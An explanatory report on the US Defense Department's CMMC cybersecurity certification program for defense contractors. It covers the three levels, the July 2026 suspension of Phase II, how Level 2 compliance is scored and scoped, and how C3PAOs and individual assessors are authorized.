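# CMMC certification levels and the third-party assessors who check defense contractors' cybersecurity

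## What CMMC is and where it stands

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a US Department of Defense (DoD) program for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computer systems. To win a contract involving such information, a company must first reach one of three CMMC levels. Depending on the level, the company checks itself, a private assessment firm checks it, or a DoD team does. In July 2026 DoD suspended the requirement for outside checks, and for now new defense contracts can require at most a self-assessment.

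DoD has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and many documents on the suspension use that name. Its statutory name has not changed, according to Byte Back, a blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell.

### What the program protects, and why DoD wanted proof

About 200,000 private companies supply DoD with everything from weapon systems to maintenance, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Roughly three quarters are small businesses. DoD calls the whole group the defense industrial base. Many of these companies keep government information on their own networks, and CMMC covers two kinds of it.

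Federal Contract Information (FCI) is information, not meant for public release, that the government provides or a company generates under a contract for a product or service. It excludes public information and simple payment data. For example, if a firm supplies boots to an Army base, the unpublished delivery schedule is FCI, but the bank details on the invoice and anything the base has posted on its public website are not.

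Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is more sensitive. It is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists controlled technical information and export-controlled data among the categories of CUI. A typical example would be an engineering drawing of a missile fin that a machine shop needs to cut the part. A rival military could learn from the drawing, and export law restricts who may see it.

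Contractors had to protect this information before CMMC existed. Since 2016, the federal government has required companies that hold FCI to apply 15 security requirements, and DoD has required those that hold CUI to apply the 110 in SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For defense work, the duty is set by a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (DFARS is DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules). According to Schwabe's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, the clause requires a contractor to safeguard the information, report a cyber incident within 72 hours and pass the same terms down to its subcontractors.

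DoD lacked a way to verify that companies did these things and mostly took their word for it. In 2019 DoD's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for CUI. The incentives help explain why. A company that overstates its security saves the cost of the controls and still gets the contract, and DoD may learn the truth only after a theft. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) maintain in *Rulemaking by Memo* that contractors attested to controls they had not put in place, and that technical specifications and program timelines leaked to US adversaries. They are critics of the suspension, but they and GAO largely agree that DoD set up CMMC to confirm that companies complied with requirements they already had.

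Levels 1 and 2 therefore add checks that contractors meet the existing 15 and 110 security requirements, respectively. Only Level 3 adds new requirements.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who checks, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor itself or, where the CUI is defense-related, a private assessment company (C3PAO), every three years |
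| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers | A DoD team (DIBCAC), every three years |

C3PAO stands for CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization. A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorizes C3PAOs under a no-cost contract with DoD. DIBCAC is the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, part of the DoD agency that manages contracts. At every level, a senior official of the contractor must also affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements.

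DoD sets the required CMMC level for each contract. The program that needs the goods picks the level based on how sensitive the information is, and the contracting officer writes it into the solicitation. A company that does not hold that level when DoD makes the award cannot win the work, which gives CMMC far more force than guidance would have. This requirement is also why the cost and supply of assessments matter so much to small firms.

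### From five levels to three

In section 1648 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, Congress required DoD to develop a consistent, comprehensive framework for the cybersecurity of the defense industrial base. DoD released the first version of CMMC in 2020. It had five levels and would eventually require all prime contractors and subcontractors to be certified by an accredited outside organization. DoD issued an interim contract rule on September 29 that year, and it took effect on November 30. Also in November, DoD signed its contract with the accreditation body that now does business as the Cyber AB.

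Contractors objected to the framework's complexity, the number of requirements and, above all, the price of independent assessments. GAO notes that many of the complaints came from small businesses. In November 2021 DoD announced a simpler program with the three levels described above. The most important change for industry was that all companies holding only FCI, and some holding CUI, could again assess themselves. DoD had therefore already backed away once from requiring outside certification for every company before the events of 2026.

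Turning the simpler version into law took another four years because DoD needed two regulations. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023) proposed the first, the program rule, on December 26, 2023, and the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set out the final text on October 15, 2024. The program rule took effect on December 16, 2024. It defines the levels, the assessors' roles and the yearly affirmation, but it does not place a requirement in any particular contract. Contracting officers do that through DFARS 252.204-7021, a clause dating from the interim rule of 2020. The second regulation, the contract rule, revised that clause. DoD published it on September 10, 2025, and it took effect on November 10, 2025, nearly six years after the act of Congress.

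DoD planned to bring the requirements into contracts in four phases over 36 months. Phase I began with the contract rule on November 10, 2025, when new contracts started to carry Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessment requirements where these applied. DoD could also choose to ask for certification by a C3PAO instead of a Level 2 self-assessment, as SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* explains.

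Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have made that option the norm for contracts involving defense-related CUI. DoD could still have postponed the certificate from the award to the start of an option period, an extension the government may choose to take up, and could have begun asking for Level 3 in suitable cases. Regular Level 3 assessments were to follow in Phase III on November 10, 2027, and McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) gives November 10, 2028 as the latest date for Phase IV, when CMMC would reach all DoD contracts.

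### The two memoranda of July 13, 2026

DoD suspended this schedule four months before Phase II was due to begin. On July 13, 2026, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memorandum titled "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion", which suspended the move to Phase II and created a task force to review the whole program within 60 days. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, issued a companion memorandum on how to carry out the suspension. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War's official release, extends the suspension to "pending and future" milestones, which include Phases III and IV. DoD cited the cost to smaller companies and a shortage of assessors.

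For new purchases, the Department of War's implementing memorandum lets program managers require only a Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessment. They may not designate Level 2 certification by a C3PAO or a Level 3 assessment by DIBCAC. This does more than delay Phase II, because it also removes the discretion program managers had under Phase I to require a C3PAO assessment. Not all lawyers read it this way. Fuentes and colleagues advise that DoD may still use that discretion, but the memorandum's wording does not allow it while the suspension lasts.

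If an open solicitation called for a C3PAO or DIBCAC assessment, program managers were to start an amendment and contracting officers were to remove the requirement as soon as practicable. The timetable for signed contracts is looser. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* quotes the direction to contracting officers to remove the requirement by modification before the next option period, or at the next scheduled administrative modification. The old terms bind until the contract is modified, so a machine shop that signed a contract with a C3PAO requirement in the spring of 2026 could still owe DoD a certificate months after the suspension.

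Davies also ruled out waivers during the review. The program rule otherwise lets senior acquisition officials waive a CMMC requirement case by case. Because new solicitations no longer require outside assessments, the ban mainly affects self-assessments, which programs can no longer waive.

The Department of War's program page describes CMMC as "paused in Phase 1", but contractors still have to protect FCI and CUI, report incidents within 72 hours, carry out the Phase 1 self-assessments and affirm their compliance every year. Those that hold CUI must also implement the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2. DoD reserved the right to make "select government-led assessments" during the pause.

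A company that makes a false yearly affirmation, even through reckless disregard for the truth, risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Fuentes and colleagues mention a $4.6 million settlement over inflated self-assessment scores. They argue that the suspension increases this risk because the official who signs will have no independent assessor's record as support. The argument is sound mainly for companies that would have passed an assessment. For a company with poor security and no whistleblower on its staff, an outside assessment was probably the greater risk.

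Voluntary certification also continues. August Schell's *CMMC Phase II Suspended* summarizes a July 15 statement by the Cyber AB that C3PAOs can still assess and certify companies at Level 2, and that assessor training and exams continue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) instead describes the suspension as pausing assessments already in progress, but the Cyber AB authorizes the assessors, so its account is the better guide to whether they are working. Companies can no longer count on a certificate being a condition of any new DoD contract.

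### What the suspension did in law

Davies and Duffey acted by memorandum, and DoD did not amend either regulation. The North Carolina Military Business Center's *CMMC Phase2 Suspension White Paper* concludes that the program rule and the contract clause remain in force as written, and that DoD has only stopped using its discretion to ask for the higher assessments. DoD could therefore restart Phase II as quickly as it stopped it. DoD would need to go through rulemaking, with a published proposal and a public comment period, to abolish outside certification permanently or change the levels.

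McLaughlin and Rishikof doubt that the memoranda are fully lawful. Under administrative law, an agency can revise its interpretation of a rule quickly and informally, but it can change a rule with the force of law only through the public process that created it. They concede that DoD may adjust the pace of a schedule set by its own rule, but argue that ordering officials to strike requirements from existing solicitations and contracts is different because it changes obligations that are already binding. They consider the ban on waivers the clearest defect, because the rule gives named officials the power to decide on waivers case by case and the memorandum forbids all of them to use it.

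Courts expect an agency that reverses itself to acknowledge the change, explain it, and take account of people who relied on the old policy. McLaughlin and Rishikof also find that neither memorandum mentions the contractors and assessment companies that had spent money relying on the November 2026 date. They find that neither explains why self-assessment, which DoD had judged unreliable, had become good enough.

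The argument about existing contracts looks weaker than the rest. C3PAO requirements were optional during Phase I, so contracting officers are now removing requirements that DoD could have left out. A contractor that agrees to a modification also has little to complain about. The complaint about reasons is harder to answer, and the point about pace may weaken with time, because a pause with no end date looks less like a schedule adjustment as the scheduled dates pass. Even a successful lawsuit might change little. McLaughlin and Rishikof themselves warn that, after recent Supreme Court decisions, a court might grant relief only to the parties before it.

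On June 23, 2026, the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules updated a proposal to extend safeguarding and incident-reporting requirements to controlled unclassified information under all federal contracts. If the proposal becomes final as drafted, requirements derived from NIST SP 800-171 will apply well beyond defense, whatever DoD decides about who should check compliance.

### The position in early December 2026

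The task force first met on July 17, and Davies committed to making its report public, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Its 60 days were due to end on September 11. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reported that on September 9 officials were still reading more than 1,100 industry responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that the pause continued.

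By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options included a narrower restart of Phase II, but DoD had approved no changes and set no new deadline, according to *CMMC Pause*, a post by Hive Systems, a security firm that sells CMMC services.

Phase II did not begin on November 10, 2026. In early December the suspension was still in place, and DoD had announced neither a restart nor a replacement. Under these terms, a machine shop that bids to make missile parts assesses its own systems against the 110 requirements, enters the result in a DoD database and has a senior company official vouch for it. No outsider has to check the shop's systems unless DoD selects it for a government-led assessment.

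## The three levels and how compliance is scored

The Department of Defense's program rule, 32 CFR Part 170, sets what a contractor must do to reach each CMMC level, which of its computers the assessment covers, and how far short it may fall and still win a contract. The July 2026 suspension changed who checks compliance for now, but not these rules. A company that assesses itself at Level 2 uses the same requirements and scoring method as one that hires a C3PAO.

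### What each level requires

The 15 requirements of Level 1 come from a clause in the government-wide purchasing rules, FAR 52.204-21. They cover basic security practices, such as giving accounts only to authorized people, wiping disks before throwing them out, escorting visitors, and keeping antivirus software current. The company assesses itself every year and enters the result, pass or fail, in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the DoD database where contracting officers look up a company's CMMC status. To pass, a company must meet all 15 requirements and cannot promise to fix one later.

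The 110 requirements of Level 2 fall into 14 families, including access control, staff training, incident response and physical security. They come from Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which NIST has since replaced with a newer edition. They include the 15 Level 1 requirements, which appear as 17 because NIST split the one on visitors and physical access into three. A company that reaches Level 2 therefore also satisfies Level 1 for the same systems. Many of the 110 requirements leave the details to the company. For example, where a requirement calls for something "periodically", the company chooses the interval, up to one year.

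Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, a supplement to the Level 2 standard. Some of them contain blanks that NIST left for organizations to fill in, but DoD has already filled these in. A Level 3 company must run a security operations center around the clock, although some of the staff may be remote or on call. It must be able to deploy an incident-response team within 24 hours. At least once a year, it must hold penetration tests, in which experts try to break into its systems. It must also hunt for intruders who have slipped past its defenses and block devices from its systems if it doesn't own or issue them. A company cannot apply for DIBCAC's assessment until it holds a final Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO for the same systems, and it must keep renewing that certificate.

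Level 3 is the only level aimed at a named type of adversary, the "advanced persistent threat." The rule defines this as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that attacks in several ways, including network intrusion, physical access and deception. It tries to establish a foothold in its target's systems to steal information or undermine a mission, and it keeps trying over a long period, adapting when defenders resist. A foreign intelligence service would fit the description. Level 3 companies must train their staff to recognize such attackers, and DoD generally reserves the level for its most critical programs and technologies.

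For Levels 1 and 2, the rule refers only to "evolving threats" and describes the harm to avoid, such as the theft of CUI, but not who might cause it. The rule does not present the 110 requirements as enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which may well want the information Level 2 companies hold.

### When Level 2 calls for an outside assessor

*CMMC Level Determination*, a briefing from the DoD's chief information officer, gives the test for whether a Level 2 company needs a C3PAO when the suspension does not apply. The test uses the National Archives' registry of CUI categories, which sorts them into groups, including one called Defense. The minimum is certification by a C3PAO if a contract involves any CUI from the Defense group, and a self-assessment if all the CUI comes from other groups.

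The Defense group includes controlled technical information, naval nuclear propulsion information and security information about DoD's critical infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring's *An Un[waiver]ing Commitment to CMMC*, a law firm's summary of the guidance. A drawing of a missile fin would normally be controlled technical information, so the machine shop that cuts the fin would need a certificate. A company that handles only service members' health records, which the registry lists under privacy, could assess itself. Program managers can require certification for CUI outside the Defense group if they see a high risk to it.

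The rule does not contain this test. It tells program managers to weigh broader factors, such as how critical the mission is, how likely an adversary is to target the information, and how much damage a security failure would do. DoD could therefore issue new guidance to change when contractors need certification rather than self-assessment, without amending the regulation. This makes a narrower restart of Phase II, one of the options from the 2026 review, easier to carry out than a change to the levels themselves.

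The requirements also apply to subcontractors. A subcontractor that handles only FCI needs Level 1. One that handles CUI needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment, or a C3PAO certificate if the prime contract calls for one. If the prime contract calls for Level 3, the subcontractor needs only a Level 2 certificate, unless DoD instructs otherwise. An attacker could therefore find some of the same information at a supplier that has none of the 24 extra Level 3 protections. Prime contractors may ask their suppliers for more than these minimums. The contract rule (Federal Register, 2025) also requires subcontractors to submit their own results and affirmations.

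CMMC exempts purchases at or below the government's micro-purchase threshold and contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. For example, a company that sells DoD the same office chairs it sells everyone else needs no CMMC status for those sales.

### Which computers count

Before an assessment, a company has to decide which of its systems the assessment will cover. The rule calls these systems the assessment scope. At Level 1, the scope includes every system that processes, stores or transmits FCI, except equipment that the company cannot fully secure, such as factory machinery. At Level 2, the company sorts its equipment into five categories, which determine how closely an assessor examines each item.

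| Category | Example at a machine shop | What the assessor checks at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets, which process, store or transmit CUI | The server that holds the missile-fin drawings | All Level 2 requirements |
| Security protection assets, which protect the systems in scope | The firewall | The requirements relevant to the asset's job |
| Contractor risk managed assets, which could handle CUI but which company policy keeps free of it | An office computer on the same network as the drawings | The company's documentation, with a limited check if it raises questions |
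| Specialized assets, which can handle CUI but which the company cannot fully secure | A computer-controlled milling machine | The company's documentation |
| Out-of-scope assets, which cannot handle CUI and protect nothing that does | Sales computers on a separate network | Nothing, but the company must be ready to justify the exclusion |

The first category is wider than it may look because CUI includes information that a company creates for the government as well as information it receives, as defined in training slides from DARPA (2026), DoD's research agency. If an engineer at the shop turns the drawing into cutting instructions for the milling machine, those instructions may be CUI too, which would put the engineer's computer in scope.

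Level 2 leaves a gap in how it treats specialized assets. The milling machine may store the shape of the missile fin, but the assessor only reads the company's description of how it manages the machine. This is a practical concession, since a shop often cannot install security software on a mill without breaking it. Level 3 closes most of the gap. DIBCAC assesses specialized assets against all 24 extra requirements and makes limited checks against the Level 2 requirements, although the company may put another device in front of the machine to supply the missing protection. Level 3 also treats contractor risk managed assets as full CUI assets, so DIBCAC assesses office computers even if company policy forbids opening drawings on them.

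The categories give companies a strong reason to confine CUI to a small part of their network, which the industry calls an enclave. Suppose a shop has 60 employees and six of them need the drawings. If all 60 computers share a network with the drawings, most will be in scope, at least as contractor risk managed assets. The shop can instead move the drawings to a separate network with six computers. The separation can be physical, with no connection between the networks, or logical, typically with a firewall that blocks traffic between them. The shop then has to meet the 110 requirements only for those six computers and the equipment that protects them.

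The rule allows employees outside the enclave to view CUI through a virtual desktop without bringing their own computers into scope. The CUI stays on a server inside the enclave, and the employee's laptop works only as a remote screen and keyboard. The laptop remains out of scope as long as it is configured to let nothing else through.

An enclave works only if the CUI stays inside it. If an estimator emails a drawing to the sales office, the sales computers store CUI too, and the company's scope no longer covers every computer that does. The company can easily miss this mistake in a self-assessment because it defines the scope itself. Its staff may check the six computers in the enclave thoroughly and never look at the other 54.

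Outside providers need similar sorting, and the main question is whether the provider is a cloud service.

- If a cloud provider handles CUI, its service must have authorization at the Moderate level or higher from FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for government use, or must meet equivalent requirements. The shop's own equipment that connects to the cloud stays in scope.
- If another kind of provider handles CUI, such as a local firm that runs the shop's servers, that provider's services become part of the shop's own assessment.
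- If a provider of either kind handles only security data, such as passwords or log files, the assessor treats its services as security protection assets, and a cloud provider needs no FedRAMP authorization.
- If a provider handles neither CUI nor security data, it is outside CMMC altogether.

In the first three cases the company needs a customer responsibility matrix, a document that states which requirements the provider meets and which remain with the company. Buying a secure cloud service meets only some of the 110 requirements. The provider may encrypt the files, but the company still has to remove the accounts of employees who leave. A provider with many defense customers may also volunteer for its own CMMC certification, which reduces the work it must do each time one of those customers is assessed.

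### How the Level 2 score works

The assessor scores each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. A requirement that does not apply counts as met. NIST divides each requirement into smaller objectives, and a company has to satisfy every applicable one. For example, the first requirement in the standard is to limit access to authorized users and devices, so a company that controls its user accounts carefully but lets any laptop join the network fails the whole requirement. Evidence must also be final, so a draft policy does not count.

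Two exceptions make this less strict. An "enduring exception" covers equipment for which full compliance is not feasible, such as a test rig that has to copy the configuration of a weapon already in service. A "temporary deficiency" covers a problem that arises after the company has implemented a requirement and for which a fix is available or on the way. In both cases, the requirement counts as met if the company documents the exception properly. A temporary deficiency has no standard deadline, but the exception generally does not cover a control that the company is still implementing for the first time. This distinction is unclear in practice, and a company that assesses itself has an incentive to interpret it in its own favor.

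The points come next. Under section 170.24 of the rule, which eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* gives in full, a company starts with 110 points and loses points for each unmet requirement:

- Five points for each of 42 requirements whose absence could lead to "significant exploitation of the network, or exfiltration of CUI". These include scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing known flaws.
- Three points for each of 14 requirements whose absence would have a "specific and confined effect". Screening people before they get access to CUI is one of them.
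- One point for each of 51 requirements with a "limited or indirect effect", such as locking idle screens or stopping people from reusing old passwords.

The remaining three requirements have their own scoring rules. One is multifactor authentication, which makes users prove who they are in at least two ways, such as a password and a code from a phone. A company loses five points if it doesn't use multifactor authentication at all, and three if it uses it only for remote users and privileged users, such as system administrators.

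Encryption is scored in a similar way. A company that does not encrypt CUI loses five points, and one whose encryption lacks federal validation loses three. Validation is stricter than many companies expect. According to ND-ISAC, a defense industry group that shares security information, the specific software or hardware that runs the encryption algorithm must have passed testing under a federal standard, FIPS 140, even if the algorithm itself is approved.

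The last of the three is the system security plan, which describes the company's systems and how it meets each requirement. It has no point value because the assessment cannot go ahead without an up-to-date plan.

Scores can fall well below zero. The possible deductions add up to 313 points, so a company with a current security plan and nothing else in place would score −203. Because the requirements are weighted, the score is not the percentage of requirements met. A company that meets 88 of the 110 requirements could score 88 if the 22 it failed were worth one point each, or zero if they were worth five points each.

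### Conditional status and the 180-day deadline

A company that meets all 110 requirements gets final Level 2 status. One that falls slightly short can get conditional status, which is good enough to win a contract, if it lists the unmet requirements in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M). The plan sets out the tasks that remain, the resources they need and the dates for finishing them. The rule imposes three conditions:

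1. The score divided by 110 must be at least 0.8, which means a score of 88 or more.
2. Each item in the plan must be worth one point. The only exception is encryption that the company uses but that lacks validation, at three points.
3. The plan must not include any of six named requirements: the system security plan, control of external connections, control of information posted publicly, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of keys and other physical access devices.

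Under the second and third conditions, a company may defer only unvalidated encryption, which is a three-point item, and 46 of the 51 one-point items. The five excluded one-point items all come from Level 1, and the other Level 1 requirements are worth three or five points at Level 2. A company therefore cannot get even conditional Level 2 status while it fails any part of Level 1.

The following cases apply the three conditions to companies that have met everything except what the first column lists.

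| Unmet requirements | Points lost | Score | Level 2 status |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 110 | Final |
| Ten deferrable one-point items, plus unvalidated encryption | 13 | 97 | Conditional |
| 22 deferrable one-point items | 22 | 88 | Conditional |
| 23 deferrable one-point items | 23 | 87 | None |
| Vulnerability scanning | 5 | 105 | None |
| Multifactor authentication for ordinary users | 3 | 107 | None |
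| Logs of physical access | 1 | 109 | None |

The company with 97 points loses ten for one-point items and three for encryption. Its ratio is 97 divided by 110, or about 0.88, which meets the first condition. It also meets the other two, because its one-point items are all deferrable and its encryption falls under the exception. The company with 105 points has a better ratio, about 0.95, and only one gap, vulnerability scanning. But that item is worth five points, so it cannot go into a plan and the company gets no status.

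This ordering is defensible for the five-point items. A company that never scans for vulnerabilities may have a serious one it does not know about, and ten minor gaps are probably less dangerous. Refusing the company with 109 points is harder to defend on security grounds, since a missing visitor log is a small risk compared with unvalidated encryption. The better argument for refusing it is that a log is easy to keep and federal contractors have been required to keep one since 2016. A well-run company is more likely to fail on multifactor authentication, because partial credit makes the gap look minor even though it blocks any status.

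In a certification assessment, the C3PAO may look again at an unmet requirement during the assessment or within ten business days afterward, if new evidence shows that the company meets it and the final report has not gone out. A company that assesses itself can fix the problem before completing its assessment, so conditional status mainly helps a company that needs to bid before it can finish the work.

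Conditional status lasts 180 days. In that time the company has to fix everything in the plan and pass a closeout assessment, which covers only the unmet items. The company does the closeout itself after a self-assessment, and a C3PAO does it after a certification assessment. If the company misses the deadline, its status expires. It then cannot win further contracts that require Level 2 for those systems until it earns a new status, and DoD can use the ordinary remedies for breach on any contract already under way. The three years until the next assessment run from the date of the conditional status and do not restart when the status becomes final.

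Level 3 scoring is simpler. Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point, and the company must already have a perfect Level 2 score. Conditional status again requires 80 percent, or 20 points, so a company may defer at most four requirements. It may not defer any of seven specific requirements, which include the security operations center, the incident-response team and the two requirements on supply-chain risk. DIBCAC carries out the closeout, again within 180 days.

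### The yearly affirmation

An assessment describes a company's systems at a single point in time, and at Levels 2 and 3 the next one may be three years away. In the meantime, the company may replace its servers, change its cloud provider or lose its only security specialist. Between assessments, the rule relies on a senior official, the "affirming official", who must be responsible for the company's compliance and have the authority to vouch for it.

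The official enters a statement in SPRS that the company has implemented the requirements for its status and will keep them in place for every system in scope. The official does this after each assessment, after the closeout of any POA&M, and every year after that. A Level 3 company affirms its Level 2 and Level 3 status separately, because C3PAOs and DIBCAC check different requirements. A company must keep the evidence behind its assessment for six years.

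Contracting officers will not award a contract, exercise an option or extend a contract unless SPRS shows both a passing result and a current affirmation, according to the Federal Register notice of the program rule (2024). Fuentes and colleagues advise executives to treat the affirmation as seriously as the financial certifications they sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They cite an $875,000 settlement with a contractor over missing security controls and false assessment scores.

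DoD can also investigate a status that looks doubtful, for example after a tip from someone who knows the company's systems. If DIBCAC then assesses the company and finds it falls short, DIBCAC's result replaces the one in SPRS. For most self-assessed companies, though, the score in the database is the one the company gave itself. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, August 2026) reported that these scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted their accuracy. Higher scores could come from better security or from more generous marking, and a contracting officer who looks only at SPRS cannot tell which.

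## How private assessors are authorized and how they assess a contractor

To get Level 2 certification, a contractor hires a private company to assess its cybersecurity instead of assessing itself. DoD needed a way to decide which companies and people it could trust to do this, so it built a chain of organizations that approve or certify one another, with a DoD office at the top. The chain still operates during the suspension for contractors that want a certificate anyway.

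### Who decides what

| Body or person | What it decides | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC program office, on the staff of DoD's chief information officer | The requirements for assessments, accreditation and training | None |
| Cyber AB | Which companies may act as C3PAOs, and the final stage of a contractor's appeal | ISO/IEC 17011, for bodies that accredit others |
| CAICO (CMMC Assessor and Instructor Certification Organization) | Which individuals may hold an assessor's or instructor's certificate | ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people |
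| C3PAO | Whether a contractor gets a certificate | ISO/IEC 17020, for bodies that carry out inspections |
| CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA) | Whether the contractor meets each requirement | None directly; the CAICO certifies CCAs under ISO/IEC 17024 |
| CMMC Certified Professional (CCP) | Nothing final; a CCP may help a CCA | None directly; the CAICO certifies CCPs under ISO/IEC 17024 |

The standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They do not deal with cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 17011, for example, covers the competence, consistency and impartiality of accreditation bodies in any field.

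The program office mainly approves what the Cyber AB writes, including the conditions for becoming a C3PAO and policies on conflicts of interest, professional conduct and ethics. Under the Department of Defense's program rule, it can also review the Cyber AB's decisions and look into claims that a conflict of interest has influenced them. The office does not choose C3PAOs or carry out assessments.

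DoD may have only one accreditation body at a time, currently the Cyber AB. Its no-cost contract with DoD can last at most ten and a half years, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). The Cyber AB has to find its own income, so it charges fees to the companies it authorizes, and the rule requires it to show the program office its plans for raising revenue.

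The Cyber AB must also pass checks of its own. *Accreditation Body*, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that sets its duties, requires accreditation bodies in an international mutual-recognition arrangement to examine its competence. DIBCAC assesses the Cyber AB's computer systems against the Level 2 requirements every three years, and its directors and staff undergo background investigations.

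Only the CAICO has authority over individual certificates, so the Cyber AB cannot make someone an assessor. To keep the exams impartial, the CAICO must separate the people who train candidates from those who test and certify them. It outlines what each exam covers, and private publishers turn the outlines into course materials that private training companies use to teach. GAO reports that the CAICO had approved 11 publishers and 46 training companies by December 2025.

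### Authorized and accredited C3PAOs

The Cyber AB can give a C3PAO one of two statuses. An authorized C3PAO has met every condition except compliance with ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, and may operate for a limited time while it works toward compliance. An accredited C3PAO has met that standard too. Both can assess contractors, and a certificate from either satisfies a contract that requires Level 2 certification.

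A C3PAO has 27 months from its authorization to comply with the inspection standard. A company authorized on December 16, 2024, the day the program rule took effect, would have until March 2027. The Cyber AB has 24 months from DoD's approval to comply with ISO/IEC 17011, and the DoD Inspector General put that deadline at December 2026 at the earliest. The extra three months presumably give the Cyber AB time to accredit C3PAOs after it meets its own standard.

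Interim status let the program start before accreditation was complete, since no C3PAO could have finished a lengthy accreditation for a program that did not yet exist. As a result, a contractor could get a certificate in 2025 from a company that had not yet shown it met the international inspection standard, and the body that authorized that company had not yet had to meet the international accreditation standard. In the meantime, DoD relied on the conditions that companies had to meet before authorization.

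### The 12 requirements for a candidate company

The Inspector General's auditors examined those conditions by reviewing the files of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. At that time a candidate company had to:

1. Apply to the Cyber AB.
2. Pay an application fee.
3. Pass the Cyber AB's background check on the company, which covered its ownership, finances and legal record.
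4. Pass a review of foreign ownership, control or influence.
5. Attend an interview with the Cyber AB about its business and its readiness to assess others.
6. Sign the C3PAO agreement and the code of professional conduct.
7. Pay an activation fee.
8. Provide proof of insurance.
9. Set up an appeals process that the Cyber AB approved.
10. Employ or contract with a CCA and a certified quality control lead, who would watch over the assessment team's work.
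11. Pass a separate background check by the program office.
12. Pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems by DIBCAC.

The Cyber AB was responsible for the first ten. The program office's background check focused on people connected with the company. An outside firm ran it, using artificial intelligence to search watchlists, news reports and other sources for links to foreign adversaries, financial crime or cybersecurity fraud.

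Much of the Cyber AB's power over a C3PAO comes from the signed agreement, which requires the company to pay its fees, stay insured and put its assessors through background checks. The code also requires the company to avoid conflicts of interest, keep clients' data confidential and report complete results. The Cyber AB can end a company's authorization for breaking either the agreement or the code, but the auditors warned that it could not enforce them without a signed copy, and it had not kept one for every company.

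Most of the requirements check whether a company is solvent, insured and free of worrying connections. DIBCAC's assessment is more demanding, but it shows that the candidate can secure its own network. Only the tenth requirement deals directly with the separate skill of judging another company's security, so the quality of an assessment depends heavily on how individual assessors qualify.

### What the 2024 rule changed

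The program rule replaced the certified quality control lead with a "quality assurance function" that each C3PAO must have. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the person who performs this function must be a CCA and cannot be on the team whose assessment they review. Quality control leads were also supposed to be CCAs, so the qualification changed little. The more useful change is that a regulation now sets the qualification and keeps the reviewer separate from the team. The Inspector General had recommended a formal certification requirement for quality control leads and accepted the new arrangement as a substitute.

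The rule also sets conditions that do not appear among the 12:

- Everyone at the C3PAO who takes part in an assessment, including the quality reviewer, needs a background investigation.
- Each assessment team must have at least two CCAs, one of whom qualifies as a lead.
- The C3PAO must keep its assessment records for six years, along with records of any organizations it has advised as a consultant.

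The review of foreign ownership has become more formal. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines the candidate, and the program office decides whether it is eligible. The candidate can go on to DIBCAC's assessment only if it is found eligible. A C3PAO must report within 15 business days any later change in the information it gave, and it loses its status if the program office finds the change disqualifying.

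In November 2024, the program office told the auditors that every company the Cyber AB had authorized under the old process would need reauthorization before it could begin assessments under the new rule. The auditors also asked what would happen after reauthorization, because a C3PAO might run into financial trouble or lose its certified staff within three years. DoD replied that C3PAOs would repeat the entire initial process every three years to be reauthorized, and that it would amend its contract with the Cyber AB so that C3PAOs report such changes promptly.

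### The CAICO moves to ISACA

At the time of the audit, the CAICO was a wholly owned subsidiary of the Cyber AB. In December 2025 the Cyber AB handed the role to ISACA, a professional association best known for certifying auditors and managers of information security. *Association takes on leading role in worldwide cybersecurity certification initiative* announced that ISACA had become the exclusive CAICO, effective immediately, and that all services would move by April 1, 2026. ISACA confirmed in April 2026 that the move was complete.

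ISACA now runs the training program, exams and certificates for CCPs, CCAs, lead CCAs and instructors. The Cyber AB still starts and manages the background investigations for CCPs and CCAs, according to ISACA's guidance for candidates.

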